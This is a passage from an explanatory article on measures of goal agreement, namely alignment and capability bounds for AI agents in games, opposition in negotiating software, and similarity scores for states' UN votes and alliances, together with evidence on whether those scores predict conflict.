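They separate alignment, which depends on the goals, from capability, which depends on how the agents play. An agent's individual capability is the share it gets of the utility it could attain, given what the others do. The group's collective capability is how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards maximal welfare, after allowing for individual mistakes. The two cars on the motorway have perfect individual capability and a collective capability of 0. If they took turns on the beach road, their collective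 capability would be 1.

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment by rescaling the agents' utilities and taking the distance between them. In their experiments, they weight all outcomes equally and use Euclidean distance, so the alignment between a person and a machine equals 1 minus the Pearson distance. They considered weighting outcomes by the game's equilibria, to ignore outcomes that self-interested agents would never reach. They decided against this because the equilibria depend on how capable the agents are, and because what happens in a game doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree. They therefore give every outcome some weight.

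That is a reasonable way to define agreement, but agreement in this sense doesn't predict outcomes well by itself. The paper proves that in one family of two-player games, every agent is perfectly rational and controlled by its owner, and collective alignment approaches 1, yet the only equilibrium is close to the worst possible result. This happens because the agents agree about nearly all outcomes but not about the ones that affect their choices.

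Their main theorem limits how far the people's average utility can fall below its maximum:

loss ≤ (4K/n)·Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r·[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from machines having the wrong goals. IAᵢ is the alignment between person i and their machine, m̂ᵢ is the size of that person's utilities, n is the number of people, and K is a constant that depends on the choice of distance. In the second term, w₀ is the machines' welfare at their worst equilibrium, w_ε is the lowest it can be given their individual mistakes, w* is its maximum, and CC is their collective capability. The factor r converts the machines' utilities into the people's. R covers the case where the machines, taken together, give some people's interests more influence than others'. If the two passengers want exactly what their cars want, only the second term, which covers cooperation, remains.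 It equals the passengers' exact loss, (1 − 0)(4 − 3) = 1.

A second result measures how much is at stake better than correlation does. It concerns the gap between ideal and maximal welfare, which is the average amount the agents must give up because they can't all have their favourite outcome. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this gap is at most K·M·(1 − CA), where M is the average size of the agents' utilities and CA is their collective alignment. The next table applies this bound to some earlier examples, with equal weights and Euclidean distance, for which K can be 1.

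| Outcomes counted | Correlation | CA | M | Limit on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.81 | 0.69 | 9.14 | 2.83 | 2 |
| D, E and F | −1 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| (10, 9.99) and (9.99, 10) | −1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

Removing A, B and C changes the correlation from 0.81 to −1 but doesn't affect the gap or its limit. The disagreement grows relative to the agents' utilities, but the spread of those utilities shrinks by the same factor. In the near-tie, the correlation is −1, which normally indicates total opposition, but the gap is almost zero.

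Because welfare here is a plain average, it requires comparing utilities between agents. If the second agent's utilities in the six-outcome example were multiplied by 4, the gap would still be 2, but F would become the best outcome and the first agent would bear the whole loss.

Sourbut and colleagues also simulated randomly generated games. In small games with about ten outcomes, alignment affected people's welfare more than capability did, probably because cooperating is easy when there are few options. In larger games the bounds were looser. Alignment was much easier than capability to estimate from a sample of outcomes, because estimating capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved.

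### Opposition in negotiations

Researchers who build negotiating software use a score called opposition. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, describe a competition in which programs bargained over several issues at once, without knowing each other's preferences. Each side's utility ran from 0 to 1, and both got 0 if they failed to agree. Opposition is the distance from the ideal point (1, 1), where both sides would get everything they want, to the nearest possible agreement. Five of the eight scenarios in the final were:

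| Scenario | Possible agreements | Opposition | Average distance to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 15,625 | 0.092 | 0.136 |
| Company Acquisition | 384 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| Grocery | 1,600 | 0.191 | 0.492 |
| Energy | 390,625 | 0.445 | 0.149 |
| Nice or Die | 3 | 0.840 | 0.000 |

In the Car scenario, a dealer and a buyer negotiate over features such as speakers and air conditioning. The best agreement for either side is worth nothing to the other, but an opposition of 0.092 means that some agreement gives both sides at least 0.908. The two sides rank the agreements on the frontier in opposite orders, as any two agents do, but they can settle with each giving up very little. In Nice or Die, the two sides have to choose between a fair agreement that is poor for both and two selfish ones that are good for one side and very bad for the other. When one side gets everything, the other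 gets at most 0.16.

The last column instead measures how much both sides can gain by searching for a better agreement. In Grocery, where two people who live together choose their shopping, they can gain a lot because the average agreement is far from the frontier. In Nice or Die, all three agreements are already on the frontier, so there is no better one to find.

Among the possible agreements, only the best compromise affects opposition, so adding mediocre ones to the list doesn't change it. If the zero of the scale is set at the fallback, meaning what the two agents get if they fail to agree, opposition also depends on the fallback. In the six-outcome example, opposition is 0.28 if both agents get 0 when they fail to agree, 0.35 if they get 2 each, and 0.71 if they get 6 each. The compromise at E is the same in all three cases, but agents with a better fallback gain less from it relative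 to what they could hope to gain.

The measures can give conflicting results even for very simple games. The next table lists the value of each measure for four examples, with a fallback of 0 for both agents. Kosoy's ratio measures how the second agent treats the first when each does what is best for itself. In the near-tie example, only the second agent has a choice.

| Example | Correlation, equal weights | Kosoy's ratio | Ideal minus maximal welfare | Opposition |
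|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (3, 3) game | −0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two cars | 0.15 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.69 | 0 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Near-tie | −1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

By correlation, the two cars have the most closely aligned goals, and the players of the (3, 3) game are mild rivals. The other three measures reverse that order. For the near-tie, Kosoy's ratio indicates as much conflict as the correlation does, because it also ignores how much is at stake. The last two measures reflect the small stakes, but one requires utilities that can be added together, and the other requires knowing what happens if the agents walk away.

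## Evidence from governments' votes and alliances

Political scientists infer what governments want from the alliances they sign and the votes they cast in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, because they cannot directly measure how much each government values each outcome. They then test whether states with similar records fight less. They have done this since the 1970s, and for much of that time they have argued about which alliances and votes should count.

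### The S score

Most recent studies use S, a score that Signorino and Ritter proposed in 1999. When it compares alliances, the list has one entry for every state in the system, including the two under comparison. A defence pact counts as 3, a neutrality or non-aggression pact as 2, an entente (a looser promise, such as to consult in a crisis) as 1, and no alliance as 0. Each state's tie to itself counts as 3. If x(i) and y(i) are the two states' ties to state i, and the weights w(i) add up to 1, then

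S = 1 − 2·Σ w(i)·|x(i) − y(i)| / 3

The 3 is the largest possible gap, so S runs from 1 for identical ties to −1 for ties that differ as much as possible. When S compares UN votes, each entry is a vote on a resolution, an abstention counts as halfway between yes and no, and the largest gap is 2.

*Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) reproduces an example from Signorino and Ritter's article, which compares Germany and Russia in 1914:

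| State | Share of Europe's capabilities | Germany's tie | Russia's tie | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 25% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Russia | 21% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 20% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 8% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Austria-Hungary | 8% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 5% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Romania | 1% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Thirteen others | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the gaps sum to 18 out of a possible 60, so S is 0.40. Two states about to go to war with each other look moderately similar, mainly because neither had an alliance with Belgium, Spain, Switzerland or ten other countries. Signorino and Ritter suggested weighting each state by an index of its capabilities, based on its share of population, industry and military strength. With those weights, S falls to −0.46.

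The weighted score looks more sensible, but 63 per cent of the weighted gap comes from the first two rows, because Germany and Russia were powerful and weren't allied with each other. Without those rows, S is 0.56 with equal weights and exactly zero with capability weights, so their ties to other states don't suggest opposition under either weighting.

Weighting countries by capability also puts most of the weight on a few of them. Häge (2011) points out in *Choice or Circumstance* that the five largest powers contributed more than half of every dissimilarity score in 1985. According to *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, a comparison of Israel and Jordan in 1950 depends much more on their ties to India than on their ties to Egypt.

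### Correcting for chance agreement

Alliances are rare, so two states will agree about most of the world simply by having no alliance with it. Häge's remedy is to compare the disagreement between two states with the disagreement that chance would produce:

1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

S also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but its expected disagreement is always half the maximum, however few alliances the states have. Cohen's kappa, one of the two alternatives that Häge recommends, calculates expected disagreement from the share of states each is allied with. Suppose two states are each allied with 20 per cent of the others but have no ally in common. They disagree about 40 per cent of the other states, the most possible with that many allies, so S is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. If each had picked its allies at random, they would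 have disagreed about 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent on average, so kappa is 1 − 0.4/0.32 = −0.25.

The other alternative, Scott's pi, assumes that both states form ties equally often. Häge prefers kappa for alliances, since a small state may have few allies only because it lacks the resources for more. He prefers pi for UN votes because voting yes takes no more resources than voting no, so a difference in how often two governments vote yes probably reflects a difference in what they want.

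For graded ties with squared gaps, kappa equals twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the two averages. Apart from that last term, this is the index of correspondence that psychologists used for couples. Kappa therefore has the same sign as the Pearson correlation, and it also depends on the list, though less than S does. Here are both measures for Germany and Russia:

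| States counted | S | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The seven named in the table above | −0.71 | −0.75 |
| All 20 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| All 20, weighted by capabilities | −0.46 | −0.62 |
| All 20, plus 20 more with no tie to either | 0.70 | 0.02 |

Adding more and more uninvolved states would push S towards 1 but kappa only towards 0.11. Chance correction limits the effect of adding these states, but it doesn't determine which states matter. Häge treats that as a separate sampling decision and notes that researchers can also apply capability weights to kappa.

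The correction greatly changes the scores of some real pairs. Measured by S, the United Kingdom's alliances were more similar to China's than to those of the United States throughout the Cold War, and about as similar to the Soviet Union's as to those of the United States. With kappa or pi, the British scores with the United States and France stay positive, while those with China and the Soviet Union are negative for most of the period. Few historians would defend the ranking that S gives, though Häge admits that plausibility is an unreliable standard for judging a measure.

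### When the agenda changes

UN votes have a different problem, because they record disagreements only about resolutions that somebody has put on the agenda. Suppose two governments vote oppositely on every resolution about a particular war and identically on everything else. If 6 of the year's 60 resolutions concern the war, S is 0.8. If the war gets worse and 30 of the next year's 60 resolutions concern it, S falls to zero, even though neither government has changed its mind about anything.

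Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, deal with this by estimating each government's position on a line for each year from 1946 to 2012, instead of counting agreements. This position is called the government's ideal point. In models of this kind, a government's support for a resolution depends on its ideal point, on how sharply the resolution divides governments along the line, and on chance. The government votes yes if its support is above an upper threshold, votes no if it is below a lower one, and abstains if it is in between.

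The model separates the agenda from preferences. For example, if abstentions are ignored, a government at position 1 might support a resolution 84 per cent of the time and a government at −1 might support it 16 per cent of the time. Thirty such resolutions produce more disagreements than six, but the model's estimates of the two positions are the same. If the second government began to support such resolutions half the time, its estimated position would move to 0.

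That inference requires the resolution to mean the same thing in both years. Otherwise, extra yes votes could come from milder resolutions or from friendlier governments. The model therefore uses resolutions with nearly identical content that came up in several sessions, and assumes that a given position leads to the same voting behaviour on them each time. These repeated resolutions fix the scale for measuring the others.

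Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, object that this model relies on strong assumptions, namely that a single dimension describes world politics and that its meaning stays the same for decades. They cite tests of similar methods on the United States Congress, where the necessary assumptions almost never held. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, found a stable second dimension only from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, and argue that leaving it out loses little.

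Even if the assumptions hold, an ideal point reflects only one division, which Bailey and colleagues interpret as governments' attitude to the liberal order led by the United States. A dispute over a river or a border has almost no effect on it unless the dispute follows that division. As *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) notes, ideal points locate countries in a shared voting space and don't measure the intensity of the relationship between any two countries.

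Counting only recorded votes also distorts similarity scores, because the score for two states can change when only other countries change their positions. The General Assembly adopts between half and nine-tenths of its resolutions by consensus, without a vote, and the usual measures ignore these. In an invented example from Häge and Hug, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union changes its position on any of ten resolutions from one year to the next. Other governments do change theirs, so two resolutions pass by consensus in the first year and four in the second. Measured disagreement between the two states rises from 0.50 to 0.67 if the consensus decisions are left out, but is 0.40 in both years if they are counted.

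In *Using Committee Amendments to Improve Estimates of State Foreign Policy Preferences* (2024), Hu, Monroe and Monroe argue that what a vote reveals depends on the procedure behind it. They find that votes on amendments in committee give more precise estimates of the positions of governments far from the centre.

### Does similarity predict disputes?

The usual outcome in these tests is a militarized dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, up to and including war. This is narrower than conflict as defined earlier. A weak state that gives way before anyone makes a threat is worse off, but no dispute appears in the data.

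*Preferences and the Democratic Peace* (Gartzke, 2000) reports one of the clearer results linking similar preferences to fewer disputes. Gartzke suspected that democracies seldom fight each other because they have less to fight about. The study used 17,910 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) from 1950 to 1985, and measured similarity by the rank correlation between two states' UN votes in the previous year. After allowing for democracy, trade, alliances, military strength and whether the states were neighbours, the coefficient on this correlation was −1.13, with a standard error of 0.27. A correlation higher by 0.5 therefore went with about 43 per cent lower odds of a dispute. Once the model included voting similarity, the effect of democracy was about half as large and no longer significant.

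Oneal and Russett, who defended the democratic explanation, replied that democracy shapes how governments vote. Democracy and the other variables in their model accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in voting similarity. Gartzke then repeated the test using only the part of similarity that those variables left unexplained, and the coefficient was −1.18. This supports his view less than it seems to. Subtracting a combination of variables that are already in a regression hardly changes the coefficient on what remains, so the second figure was bound to be close to the first. The coefficient on democracy did change, becoming significant again because the variation it shared with similarity was now attributed to democracy alone. The data can't show which of the two that shared variation should be attributed to.

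The results for war are much less encouraging. Häge reanalysed a 2007 study by Gartzke, with about 158,000 observations from after the Second World War, and tried several measures of similarity in UN voting. A positive coefficient means that more similar states were more likely to go to war:

| Measure | Coefficient | Standard error | Change in odds of war if similarity rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
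| S, as Gartzke calculated it | 2.39 | 0.85 | × 3.3 |
| S, absolute gaps | 3.41 | 0.99 | × 5.5 |
| S, squared gaps | 3.60 | 1.18 | × 6.0 |
| Scott's pi | 1.19 | 1.00 | × 1.8 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.08 | 1.08 | × 0.96 |

All three versions of S are significant in the wrong direction, and neither corrected measure is significant. An increase of 0.5 is a bigger step for S than for the corrected measures, because most S scores are near the top of the scale. The kappa result doesn't show that similarity is irrelevant, because its 95 per cent confidence interval for a 0.5 increase runs from about a third of the odds of war to nearly three times the odds.

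The choice of measure also affected conclusions about other causes of war. The democracy score of the more democratic state became a significant predictor of war when the model included any version of S, but not when it included pi or kappa. Häge reports in an online appendix that the results of two further studies, which used alliances instead of votes, also depended on the measure.

One possible reason for the wrong sign is that neighbours with a territorial dispute often belong to the same voting bloc. They may agree on colonialism, trade and disarmament, which fill the UN agenda, while fighting over a border that never comes to a vote. *Disunited Nations* (2018), which compares governments' UN speeches with their votes, gives the example of India and Pakistan in 1999, when they fought the Kargil War. Their disagreement was obvious in their speeches but much less so in their votes.

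Combining votes and alliances seems to improve predictions of conflict. Gallop and Minhas (2021), in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, treat the two as layers of one network, so the score for a pair of states also reflects patterns in their relations with third states. Their model predicted conflicts in held-out data decisively better than models based on S or ideal points. This is a harder test than finding a significant coefficient, because a measure can fit past disputes well without predicting new ones.

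### What votes and alliances reveal

Alliances are weaker evidence of shared goals than the word suggests. In the data behind *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, only about 35 per cent of alliances include a promise of defence, while 56 per cent include a promise not to attack each other. States often sign non-aggression pacts because they distrust each other. By contrast, the data show no formal alliance between the United States and Israel since 1991. The paper rejects the 0-to-3 scale of alliance strength, since a non-aggression pact isn't clearly a stronger tie than a promise to consult, and recommends recording only whether an alliance exists. Häge also advises against the scale, and uses it only to allow comparison with earlier studies.

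Voting takes fewer resources than maintaining an alliance, which Gartzke counts as an advantage. Someone who prefers Ferraris may still drive a Ford because of the price, so choices that require a lot of resources can be a poor guide to preferences. But governments also vote strategically. Häge and Hug mention that governments may yield to pressure from stronger states, trade votes across resolutions, or join a consensus to avoid looking defeated at home. As the last motive suggests, a state isn't a single agent with one utility function, and its vote may reflect domestic disagreement as much as a view about the resolution.

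Causation may also run the other way. Two states at peace have time to develop common positions, and two that have just fought may vote against each other out of resentment. Gartzke acknowledges that conflicts probably affect UN voting, and therefore uses the previous year's votes. A one-year lag helps with sudden quarrels but does little for rivalries that last for decades.
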